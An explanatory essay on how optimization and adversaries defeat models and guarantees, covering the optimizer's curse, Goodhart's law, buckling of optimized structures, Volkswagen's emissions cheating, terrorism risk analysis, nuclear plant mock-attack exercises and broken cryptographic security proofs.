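Selection causes trouble even when a model has no gap, only random error. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each is right on average, the chosen option will on average be worth less than estimated.

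Their simplest example has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a decision maker who picks that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their figures for longer lists. The average disappointment is 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives about 3.2 for a thousand options and 4.9 for a million.

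Ben-Haim's notes also contain a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative. In the proof, the pick is the option with the highest estimate, and the best is the option with the highest true value. The disappointment is the pick's estimate minus its true value.

- The best option is worth at least as much as the pick, so the disappointment is at least the estimate of the pick minus the true value of the best.
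- The pick has the highest estimate, so that difference is at least the estimate of the best minus the true value of the best.
- The estimates are unbiased, so this last difference is zero on average.

The effect shrinks when some options really are better than others, because the choice then depends more on true value and less on estimation error. Smith and Winkler first overstated how much it shrinks because of an error in a simulation. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives larger figures. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, although the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

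The effect is also smaller when the options share errors. If a world model overstates the output of every command by the same amount, it still ranks the commands correctly, and selection does no extra damage. The extra damage comes from errors that differ between options.

Developers of AI systems face the curse when they compare many candidates on one test, because the winner's apparent performance is too high. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) studies this case. Suppose a developer tests a thousand candidates on 1,000 cases each, and every candidate truly fails in 1% of cases. A typical candidate will show ten failures. If the candidates fail independently, the best will usually show only one or two, and so will look five to ten times safer than it is. In practice the candidates will probably fail on some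 of the same cases, which makes the exaggeration smaller.

Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates with scepticism and combining them with a prior estimate, which is what the analyst would have believed before the analysis. Suppose that the true values of the options vary as much as the errors do. The analyst should then move each estimate halfway towards the average. Measured in standard deviations of the error above that average, the best of ten estimates will be about 2.2 on average and its true value about 1.1. For the best of a thousand, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. The longer search roughly doubles both the disappointment and the true value of the choice. So in this simple setting searching more is worthwhile, as long as nobody takes the winning estimate at face value.

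Ben-Haim objects that the analyst has to get the prior probabilities from somewhere. One answer is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the spread of the estimates to infer how much the true values vary. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used this method, as did a similar paper a year later. It works when there are many comparable options with comparable errors. But an error that affects one command in a million hardly changes the spread of the estimates for the others, so a correction that fits ordinary errors will have little effect on the prediction for 483920.

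### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a measure stops tracking a goal once somebody optimizes the measure. For a safety guarantee, the measure is the world model's prediction, and the goal is what should happen in reality.

In the *regressional* form, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. This is essentially the optimizer's curse, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest form to overcome, because Bayesian corrections work on it.

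In the *extremal* form, the measure tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not outside it. The cause may be a simplified model that omits terms too small to notice in ordinary data, or a change in how the world works beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds above the instrument's design limit. Damage estimates based on such readings will be roughly right on most days and badly wrong in a severe storm.

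Extremal errors break the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound when engineers measure ε on typical behaviour. *Embedded Agency* explains that typical outputs avoid the problem, but optimizing too hard leads away from what is typical. Extremal errors are also harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they appear suddenly.

How much damage this does depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, or how often very large discrepancies occur. Optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal in the weak form of the law and harmful in the strong form. Long tails favour the harmful outcome.

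The plant can illustrate this if we consider plans instead of single commands. Suppose the true values of the plans follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The model predicts the value of nearly every plan exactly, but for one plan in a million it predicts 100 when the plan is only average. A planner draws plans at random and picks the one with the highest prediction.

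| Plans compared | Chance that the planner picks an overrated plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1.8 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0 |

Searching longer gives better results up to about 100,000 plans. Beyond that, the search mostly finds plans that the model overrates, and after ten million plans the result is no better than a plan drawn at random. If the overrated plans were harmful, with a true value of −10, the average result at a million plans would be about −4.5. The planner that Tian and colleagues studied showed a similar rise and fall, although its errors were presumably less simple.

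In the *causal* form, optimizing changes the relationship, so a model can fail even if it was accurate before. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a developer who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, but building many windmills in one area slows the wind. An AI system whose actions change the behaviour of the people around it can make its own world model out of date in the same way.

The *adversarial* form involves another party with different goals. The best-known example is a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. The other three forms need no second party, so search can defeat a measure without malice, even when no one disagrees about the goal.

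### Structures with the margin optimized away

Structural engineers have known a similar problem for decades. A thin column can buckle, or suddenly bend sideways, under a load far too small to crush its material. In the 1970s, the engineers J. M. T. Thompson and G. W. Hunt drew attention to structures whose efficiency makes them very sensitive to small flaws. A lattice column, for example, can buckle as a whole, or its individual bars can buckle. If the bars are stronger than the whole column needs, a designer can thin them to save material, so optimization tends to bring the two kinds of buckling to about the same load. A slight flaw can then set off both together, and the column fails below its calculated strength.

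In *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames by an asymptotic approach*, Ferrari and Sigmund (2025) used a program to distribute a fixed amount of material among 1,504 possible bars to make a column as stiff as possible. When the program's instructions did not include buckling, it produced a column that deformed about 80% less than the starting design but had only 16% of the starting design's calculated buckling load. The program removed most of the original resistance to buckling because nothing in the objective rewarded it.

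They then required the column to have at least the original buckling load, or at least twice that load. To check the results, they simulated a sideways push that the optimization had not included, equal to 0.1% of the main load. The starting design carried more than its calculated buckling load, but the two optimized designs failed at 90% and 88% of theirs. The simulated bars in these truss columns had no stiffness against bending. When Ferrari and Sigmund repeated the exercise with bars that resist bending, the shortfall was only 1% to 2%.

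Adding constraints on how the column behaves just after it starts to buckle removed the weakness. The new designs held more than their calculated buckling loads, but under load they deformed more than the stiffest design, by 20% in the truss version and 37% in the version with bending stiffness. The weakness can also be present before optimization. In a different frame, the starting design fell 13% short of its calculated load, and the version optimized with a buckling constraint fell 10% short.

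These results come from simulation, but physical tests point the same way. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico, Hunt and colleagues (2001) compressed five aluminium panels until they collapsed. They had designed the panels with an optimization program based on a simple theory of buckling. Different kinds of buckling interacted in the final failure of every panel, and the researchers highlighted a violent and unpredictable form of collapse.

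An ordinary structure usually has spare material in places where nobody calculated that it was needed, and this material protects against some of the errors that nobody thought of. An optimizer removes it unless engineers have written the margin down as a requirement.

### Volkswagen's emissions test

Volkswagen's evasion of diesel emissions tests is an example of deliberate search. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, on a fixed driving cycle. Volkswagen's engine software detected the test conditions and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test, so the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the rules allowed. American regulators made this public in 2015.

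Because the software took account of the test, the cars passed whether or not they were clean on the road, and regulators could learn no more from a hundred passing laboratory results than from one. If the software had ignored the test, a hundred passing results would have been strong evidence that the cars were clean.

Manufacturers can produce part of the gap between laboratory and road emissions without cheating. Engineers who keep adjusting an engine and retain whichever settings lower the laboratory result will tend to end up with ones that suit the laboratory's speeds and temperatures, even if other settings would be cleaner in ordinary traffic. Whether or not the manufacturer cheated, more tests on the same cycle would not reveal the difference. Researchers discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by measuring the cars on the road.

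## What happened when risk analysts applied natural-hazard methods to attackers?

Before 2001, insurers mostly charged whatever customers would pay for terrorism cover. After the attacks of 11 September, they wanted estimates like those they had for earthquakes and hurricanes, and the United States government wanted to know which of the country's many possible targets to protect. Analysts began with the methods engineers had developed for accidents and natural hazards.

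Woo, in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, adapted these methods for Risk Management Solutions, a company that models catastrophe losses. He distinguished estimating a risk from predicting an event. Nobody can predict the next large earthquake in California, but an analyst can estimate the yearly chance that earthquake losses will exceed a given amount. Woo thought insurers could have the same kind of estimate for terrorism, but only with a different model of the hazard. An earthquake is no more likely to shake the weakest building in a region than any other. Terrorists, however, can choose their weapons and targets, and Woo expected them to prefer those that offered the least resistance.

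The formula for floods also treats each year as independent of the last. Woo argued that a successful major attack makes governments tighten security, so terrorists do better to wait until vigilance fades. In his simplest model, security is either relaxed or strict, and major attacks succeed only while it is relaxed. If attacks succeed at a rate U during relaxed periods, and strict security relaxes at a rate V, the long-run frequency of successful attacks is UV/(U + V). If U is 1 per year and V is 0.5 per year, a successful attack comes on average every three years, because security takes two years to relax and an attack takes another year to succeed. If the government maintains its precautions for longer, so that V falls to 0.1 per year, the interval grows to 11 years. This interval resembles a return period, but it depends on the defenders' behaviour.

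### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which the government created after the attacks by merging 22 agencies, relied on a simpler formula:

Risk = probability of an attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequence of a successful attack

Analysts call the three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. The formula is a short form of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers first developed for nuclear reactor accidents.

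Suppose analysts put the yearly chance of an attack at 10% for a port and 2% for a stadium, and an attack on either has a 50% chance of succeeding and killing 1,000 people. The risk is then 50 expected deaths a year at the port and 10 at the stadium. If new defences cut the port's vulnerability from 50% to 10%, the formula gives 10 expected deaths at each, and the total falls from 60 to 20. But that total is right only if attackers keep choosing the port as often as before. If they all switch to the stadium, the chance of an attack there rises to 12% and the total is 60 again.

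In 2006 DHS completed a much more elaborate assessment of bioterrorism, and that August the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, convened a committee to review its methods. In its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the committee concluded that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted the results, that some of the probability models were needlessly complicated, and that some were far more detailed than the data could support. Those faults would damage a flood assessment just as badly. The committee also questioned how DHS had modelled terrorists' behaviour.

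DHS had used event trees, which divide an attack into a sequence of steps and give each branch a probability. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the same National Academies report, concludes that event trees alone are not enough for terrorism, because it involves intelligent adversaries who make decisions. Suppose a terrorist group can choose between a biological agent that would kill 100 people and another that would kill 10,000. An analyst who gives each choice a 50% probability will calculate an average of 5,050 deaths. If the group knows which agent is deadlier and wants to kill as many people as possible, the right figure is 10,000.

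In a 2010 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities to assess terrorism risk. They considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of that risk. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorists and natural or engineered systems.

### When the attacker does research

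Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that terrorists, unlike natural hazards, can study the defender's estimates and their own options before acting.

An attacker's response to an estimate can make it wrong or right. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them and the bottom two because they probably would not work, so he chooses the third. The attacks that the experts ranked highest then have no chance of happening. A different attacker might trust the experts and choose the attack they rank as most likely to succeed. Their prediction would then come true even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

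Vulnerability also depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait. Suppose the chance that an attack would succeed varies from day to day, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely. An attacker who picks a day at random will succeed 50% of the time, but one who waits for a day when the chance is at least 90% will succeed about 95% of the time, after an average wait of ten days.

Secrecy would prevent some of these problems, but Brown and Cox gave another example in which the attacker never sees the defender's analysis. He has two plans, A and B, and can carry out only one. Both sides initially believe that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can afford either heavy protection against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or light protection against both, which cuts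 the deaths from either to 200,000. Neither option changes the chance of success. The attacker wants only to succeed, so he picks the plan more likely to work.

If he learns nothing more, he picks B. Heavy protection against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), and light protection against both saves an expected 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000). In this case, a conventional analysis leads to the right choice, which is to protect against B.

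Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. With probability 60% he learns that it will, and he carries it out. Otherwise he tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Heavy protection against B still saves an expected 540,000 lives, but it does nothing when the attacker turns to A. Light protection against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. Light protection is now the better choice, although the defender knows no more about A and B than before.

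If the attacker can investigate both plans, and picks A when both would work, he attacks with A 30% of the time and with B 42% of the time. The remaining 28% of the time, neither plan would work and he does not attack. The expected deaths in each case are as follows.

| Protection | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker can investigate B | Attacker can investigate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
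| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

When a defender does not know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox advise choosing the protection whose worst case has the fewest expected deaths. In this table that is light protection against both, with at most 144,000 expected deaths. If the attacker learns nothing, this choice leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than the best alternative.

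They also suggest that better information for attackers can reduce the threat, because an attacker who can investigate both plans sometimes does not attack at all. In their example, however, he gives up only the attacks that would have failed, and being able to investigate raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%.

The attacker's research does not always change which plan is better. Suppose it could only move the estimate for B to 80% or 40%, and the estimate for A to 35% or 25%. B would remain the better plan whatever the attacker learned, so the defender should still concentrate on B.

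Past records can mislead for a related reason. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack B was easier than attack A for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers had succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers 5% with A and 10% with B. But A had the higher overall success rate, 46% of 1,100 attacks compared with 11% of 1,011 for B, because elite attackers had carried out nearly all the type A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all the type B attacks. A defender who looked only at the overall rates might strengthen the defences against A. If that pushed everyone towards B, the success rate in each group would roughly double.

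Brown and Cox made up all these numbers, so their examples prove that the conventional method can produce bad recommendations but don't show how often it does. They also cite research in which experts predicted the actions of foreign governments and political leaders slightly less accurately than random guessing. If the same is true of predictions about terrorists, estimates of the threat will be poor, and an elaborate formula will not correct them.

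### Whether to concentrate or spread defences

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how to divide a limited budget among several sites, assuming that each extra unit of money reduces the damage at a site by a constant amount. When the threat is random, it is best to concentrate the money on the sites where it has the greatest effect. Against a strategic opponent, the money should be spread to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site or sites. Both policies differ from the common practice of dividing money proportionally among sites.

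Suppose a defender has $10 million to protect two towns. A disaster would cause damage of 100 in the first town and 90 in the second, and each million spent reduces the damage by 5 in the first and by 4 in the second. If a storm is equally likely to hit either town, the whole budget should go to the first, where it does more good. The damage would then be 50 in the first town and 90 in the second, for an average of 70. But an attacker would choose the second town and cause damage of 90. If the defender instead spends about $5.6 million on the first town and $4.4 million on the second, the damage is about 72 in both, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. This split raises the average storm damage only slightly, from 70 to about 72, but lowers the damage from an attack from 90 to about 72.

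In Brown and Cox's example, the attacker does not care how many people die. If he instead wanted to kill as many people as possible and could see the protection, heavy protection against B would make him switch to A, with 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000 expected deaths, even if he did no research. With light protection against both, he would choose B, with 120,000 expected deaths. A defender facing such an attacker should therefore spread the protection, whether or not the attacker can investigate his plans.

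### Keeping probability but modelling the attacker

Probability can still be useful against attackers if analysts derive the chance of each attack from what the attacker wants and knows, rather than asking experts for a fixed number. Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002) proposed such a model in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, several years before the dispute in *Risk Analysis*. They argued that without some quantification the government could hardly compare the benefits of different countermeasures.

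In Paté-Cornell and Guikema's model, analysts estimate how much each terrorist group would value each kind of attack and how likely the group thinks each attack is to succeed. The product is the attack's expected value to the group. The analysts assume that the group chooses each attack with a probability proportional to its expected value, then multiply by the probability that the group intends to attack at all. Countermeasures change the terrorists' chances of success, and so change the probabilities of the attacks. Paté-Cornell and Guikema also wanted analysts to update the model after each period, as a game in which both sides learn.

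If the attacker values success equally under plans A and B above, this method gives them expected values in the ratio 0.3 to 0.6, so he chooses A with probability one third and B with probability two thirds. Heavy protection against B then leaves 140,000 expected deaths, while light protection against both leaves 100,000. Spreading the protection is therefore better under this model, even though it uses ordinary probabilities throughout. Paté-Cornell and Guikema explain that spreading the probability over several attacks partly reflects the defender's uncertainty about what the terrorists want. If analysts knew the terrorists' preferences exactly, they could assign a probability of one to the terrorists' best plan.

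Later work called adversarial risk analysis takes the same general approach. The defender models the attacker's decision, including what the attacker may believe and want, and uses the uncertainty in that model to calculate probabilities for the attacker's actions.

Brown and Cox allowed for this approach, writing that analysts can model what the attacker might learn, for example with decision trees or game trees. They objected to replacing such a model with expert guesses about what he will do, so the disagreement is narrower than it seems. Probability also helps when the defender is unsure how much the attacker can find out. In their example, light protection against both plans is the better choice if the chance that he can investigate B is above 62.5%.

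Modeling the attacker has weaknesses too. Paté-Cornell and Guikema assumed that each attacking group behaves fairly rationally and plans only one kind of attack at a time, and they used made-up numbers for illustration. Analysts still have to guess what the group values, and the model assigns no probability to kinds of attack they have not listed.

### How nuclear regulators use both methods

A reactor core can melt because a pipe breaks or because an attacker blows up the pumps. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment alongside the design basis for accidents, but for attackers the NRC sets a design-basis threat. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* defines this threat by the adversary's characteristics, equipment, attack mechanisms and tactics. Plants must defend against it no matter how unlikely such an attack is.

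Both methods use the target set, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably lead to serious damage to the fuel. A safety engineer estimates how likely all the parts of a set are to fail together, whereas an attacker tries to disable them all.

The NRC tests the guards with mock attacks, which it calls force-on-force exercises. Until the changes that began in 2026, each plant had an inspection with two exercises every three years. In the first phase, inspectors tour the site, study the guards' strategy and use a model of the plant to run through possible attacks. They then write scenarios that probe for weaknesses, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. In the second phase, mock attackers try to reach a target set and simulate destroying it. Electronic equipment simulates gunfire, and a separate shift of guards protects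 the plant during the exercise.

In these exercises, experienced people on the defender's side search for a way in, so a pass is stronger evidence of security than a year without an attack. But two passes are evidence about only two of the attack scenarios that the design-basis threat allows. If the inspectors picked scenarios at random and the guards would lose in one in five, the plant would still pass both exercises 64% of the time.

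The earliest published results were poor. Edwin Lyman, the director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives a critic's history of the programme in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). He reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants, and the guards at 27 of them (47%) had failed to stop the mock attackers, even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. The NRC ended the programme that summer under pressure from the industry, then reinstated it after staff members took their objections to the press.

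After the 2001 attacks, the NRC suspended the exercises for a review, then relaunched them in a new form in November 2004. Congress made them compulsory in 2005. In 2025 the NRC held 33 exercises, including those at a plant that makes nuclear fuel. It judged 30 effective, 1 marginal and 2 ineffective. An exercise is marginal if the attackers damage part of a target set but not all of it. From 2018 to 2025, the NRC judged eight exercises ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

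Lyman agrees that security has improved considerably since the 1990s, though he puts the current failure rate at about 5% to 10% of plants a year. By the NRC's count, about 6% of exercises were ineffective in 2025, and none were in 2020 or 2024. The NRC redesigned the exercises, so the older and newer figures are not strictly comparable, but a fall from 47% is too large to dismiss.

In background material for a 2026 staff proposal, the NRC reported that these tests still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in security plans, even after many earlier inspections. The exercises have also led inspectors to advise guards on how to move and identify targets so that they do not shoot each other. Flood engineers rarely have a comparable test, because nobody can subject a power station to a realistic tsunami.

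### Who decides how strong the attacker may be?

The design-basis threat has a limit, like the wave height assumed for a sea wall, and the attacks of 2001 exceeded it. According to Lyman, the main worries before then were vehicle bombs and ground assaults. The NRC later increased the assumed size of the attacking force, but it has never required plants to defend against jets or drones.

There has to be some limit on the attacks a plant must withstand, because a private company cannot be expected to defeat an army. Lyman himself accepts that there is no practical way to protect a plant against a hijacked airliner. The difficulty is deciding who sets the limit and on what grounds. Engineers may choose the wrong wave height for a sea wall, but they can at least compare it with records of the sea. Officials who choose an attacking force have much less to check it against, and plant owners have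 a financial reason to prefer a weaker force.

In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff planned to limit the exercises further. They would adopt a scoring method, which the industry was still developing, to cap how many features of the design-basis threat one mock attack can combine. They wanted scenarios to be challenging but "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". They also planned to stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow unguarded openings, and to check those routes through other inspections.

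The staff had practical reasons for the cap. Simulated attacks contain artificial features that can distort the results, and the outcome of a very complicated one may depend more on the simulation than on the guards. The staff acknowledged that the cap could lead people to think the exercises do not test the full threat. That belief would be justified, because a test that fits what guards can handle is useful for training them but cannot show how they would fare against an attacker who combines more tactics. The staff also expected the new method to focus on the "most probable attributes" of an attack. Brown and Cox's objection applies here, since an attacker who learns which tactics officials consider probable can choose others.

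In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners went further than their staff had recommended (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). They gave plant operators a larger part in writing the scenarios, and decided that after the current three-year cycle the NRC would stop leading drills and instead observe one exercise run by the operator. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) dates the end of the NRC-led drills to 2028. The commissioners also told the staff to adjust their oversight promptly if performance declines significantly.

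Operators had asked for an end to the NRC-led exercises. The industry and the NRC staff argue that the old system encouraged people to treat exercises as contests to win instead of chances to find and correct weaknesses. This argument has some force, because people who fear a failing grade may spend their effort disputing the scenario. The NRC also says the changes use operators' resources better, and that plants must still meet the requirements to defend themselves.

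But independence matters more when the test is a search for weak points. An operator that designs its own mock attack may unintentionally avoid them, and so may attackers who work for it. According to Lyman, the industry proposed observer-only exercises before 2001, and David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's tests, dismissed the idea as "rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman also considers the 2026 decision legally dubious. The 2005 law requires the NRC itself to conduct security evaluations that include these exercises at least every three years, and to limit conflicts of interest.

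The older programme was not fully independent either. Since 2004 or later, industry bodies and plant owners have managed the mock attack teams under the supervision of NRC inspectors and military advisers. The public will also find it harder to judge the effect of the changes, because the commissioners accepted the staff's proposal to remove the labels "effective" and "ineffective". This will end the annual count of failed exercises that allows a comparison with the 1990s.

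### Preparing for the loss instead of the cause

Some defences do not depend on predicting who or what will cause the damage. Brown and Cox recommend that governments spend less effort guessing where terrorists will strike and more on resilience, the ability of a system to keep working or recover quickly. They note that the American homeland security strategy of 2007 moved in this direction, and that resilience limits the harm from natural disasters and accidents as well as attacks. For an electricity network, planners would ask whether losing a substation would cause a blackout, as well as how likely an attack on it is.

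The NRC applied a similar idea after 2001 when it required American nuclear plants to prepare for losing a large part of the site to fire or explosion. Operators had to be able to cool the fuel without the normal equipment, for example with portable pumps. The requirement was a response to terrorism, but a pump with its own engine can be just as useful after a flood.

The tsunami at Fukushima left the reactors without the power they needed for cooling. Portable pumps and power supplies would have addressed that problem directly, whatever had caused it. They would have improved the plant's chances but not guaranteed a safe outcome. To prevent the meltdowns, the equipment would have had to be out of the water's reach, and workers would have had to bring it through the debris and connect it within hours. They would also have needed to lower the pressure in the reactors before ordinary pumps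 could force water in.

The same equipment needs different protection against an attacker. Storing it on high ground, away from the main buildings, protects it from a tsunami, but an attacker who has studied the site, or an insider who knows the emergency plans, may destroy it before attacking the reactor. The operator therefore has to guard it or hide some of it.

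## How have mathematical security proofs held up against attackers?

Nuclear plants have faced few real attackers, so regulators test the guards with mock attackers. Cryptography has a much fuller record of real attacks. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have proved theorems about what attackers cannot do, while researchers, criminals and governments have kept trying to break the systems. More recently, programmers have begun to write verified software, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. Both kinds of guarantee, like those that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for AI, hold relative to a model.

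### What a security proof establishes

A security proof begins with a threat model, which lists the attacker's powers, and a definition of what counts as breaking the system. It then shows that no attacker with those powers can break the system unless a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard, such as factoring very large numbers, turns out to be easy.

Suppose two banks share a secret key and use it to detect forged payment orders. The sender computes a 128-bit tag from the order and the key, and the receiver recomputes the tag to check it. In the threat model, the attacker may see the correct tags for as many orders as he likes, including ones he wrote himself. He wins if he then produces the correct tag for an order whose tag he has not seen. The hard problem is telling the tags from random numbers without the key.

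The proof has two steps:

- If the tags really were random numbers, the ones the attacker had seen would not help him with the next. A single guess would succeed with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or less than one in 10³⁸.
- If an attacker could forge real tags much more often, say 1% of the time, anybody could use him to tell real tags from random numbers, because he would succeed 1% of the time with real tags and practically never with random ones. By assumption, nobody can tell them apart.

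The chance of a forgery is at most 2⁻¹²⁸ + δ, where δ is the largest advantage anyone can gain in distinguishing the tags from random numbers in the time available.

This argument does not depend on the attacker's method, so it covers methods that nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot do. The proof overapproximates the attacker's behaviour, just as the robot arm's model allowed a hand to move anywhere within reach.

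The proof covers only the attacker's listed powers and the stated definition of forgery. This attacker sees orders and tags, but not how long the receiver takes to check them. Resending an old order with its old tag doesn't count as forgery, although the bank may pay twice.

*Security Protocols in a Nutshell* (2016) argues that a proof is irrelevant if its threat model underestimates real attackers or if its guarantee does not match what users need. Some proofs have also been wrong, partly because few people check them in detail.

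Many proofs also rely on the idealised assumption that a hash function, which turns a message into a short scrambled number, is perfectly random. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* proves that some schemes are secure under this assumption but insecure with every real hash function. Its examples are artificial, and practical schemes with such proofs have mostly held up well, but a proof of this kind does not by itself guarantee that a real system is secure.

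### Timing and memory faults

Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that attackers could recover secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them. A simple implementation of RSA, a widely used encryption method, works through the secret key bit by bit and does more work for a 1 than for a 0, so the total time depends on the key. As with the digits of the dangerous plant command, timing measurements give the attacker feedback on parts of the key, so his effort grows roughly with the key's length instead of the number of possible keys. The attack needed little computing power and, besides the timings, often only known ciphertexts, or encrypted messages.

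The attack worked because the attacker could see more than the results of the computation, while the mathematical problem behind RSA remained as hard as before. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* (2025), power consumption and patterns of memory use can leak secrets in the same way, and flaws in implementations are a greater risk than weaknesses in the algorithms.

Programmers responded with constant-time code, in which neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on the secret. Cryptographers could then extend the model to give the attacker a complete list of those instructions and addresses. They prove a program safe by showing that, for any fixed public inputs, the list is the same whatever the secret.

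The wider model also failed to cover some attacks. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early, including instructions the program would never reach. In 2022 the Hertzbleed attack exploited processors that change speed with their power consumption. Because power consumption depends on the data, even a program with a fixed list of instructions could take longer for some secrets than for others.

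Rowhammer attacks undermine a different assumption, that memory keeps its contents until a program changes them. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges, and in 2014 researchers reported that rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of cells could flip bits in neighbouring rows. In 2015 a team at Google used this to take full control of a computer from an ordinary program. A proof that software never writes to a protected location is of little use if an attacker can change its contents without writing to it.

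Cosmic rays and other natural causes flip bits at random, and engineers have long protected against this with error-correcting memory. The usual design corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two, which is enough because random flips rarely hit the same block together. Researchers in Amsterdam later showed that a Rowhammer attacker could flip enough bits in one block to get past the correction.

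*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) attributes such attacks to the difference between a program and the machine that runs it. Correctness proofs usually describe the state of the program but not that of the hardware. The machine code that a compiler produces can also differ from the source code that people analyse.

### The proof for SSH

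Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to remote computers. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) described security problems in its encryption and proposed changes, based on an analysis they first published in 2002. They proved that the modified protocol protected privacy and integrity even against attackers who could choose messages, submit altered ciphertexts and watch how the receiver reacted.

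*Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) presented an attack that recovered parts of encrypted messages and also applied to a version of the protocol that the proof covered. An SSH packet starts with an encrypted field that gives its length. The receiver has to decrypt this field to know how many bytes to wait for, and only then can it check whether anyone has tampered with the packet. How long the receiver waits therefore reveals something about the decrypted content. The model behind the proof did not include this leak because it assumed that packets arrived whole and that the receiver handled each in a single step.

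One form of the attack recovered 14 bits of a message from OpenSSH, the most common SSH implementation, with probability 2⁻¹⁴ (one in 16,384). A blind guess at 14 bits is right just as often, but this attacker can tell when the attack has succeeded. Another form recovered 32 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁸, about 16,000 times better than guessing. This was a serious hole in the guarantee, but it was not an easy way to read people's sessions, because failed attempts break the connection and the attacker therefore needs a secret that the user sends repeatedly.

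Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, then proved the security of SSH with a different encryption mode, in a model that included how the receiver handles the length field. They described the earlier analysis as partially invalidated. However, according to *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, a scan in late 2015 found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the 2009 attack and a further 20,000 vulnerable to a new one.

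### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2 is a security standard for Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key, and researchers had proved this handshake secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the KRACK attack, which makes a device reinstall a key it is already using.

Wi-Fi encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits generated from the key and a packet counter. Reinstalling the key resets the counter, so the device generates the same streams again. If two packets use the same stream and the attacker knows the content of one, they can work out the other.

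The proofs had established that the key stays secret and that both parties are who they claim to be. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* notes that the attack contradicts neither result, because the proofs did not model when a device should install the key. The encryption is safe only if the counter never repeats under one key, and the proof of the handshake did not cover that condition. The vulnerability was easy to understand once somebody had pointed it out. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) calls it "pretty straightforward" and asks why it had lasted so many years.

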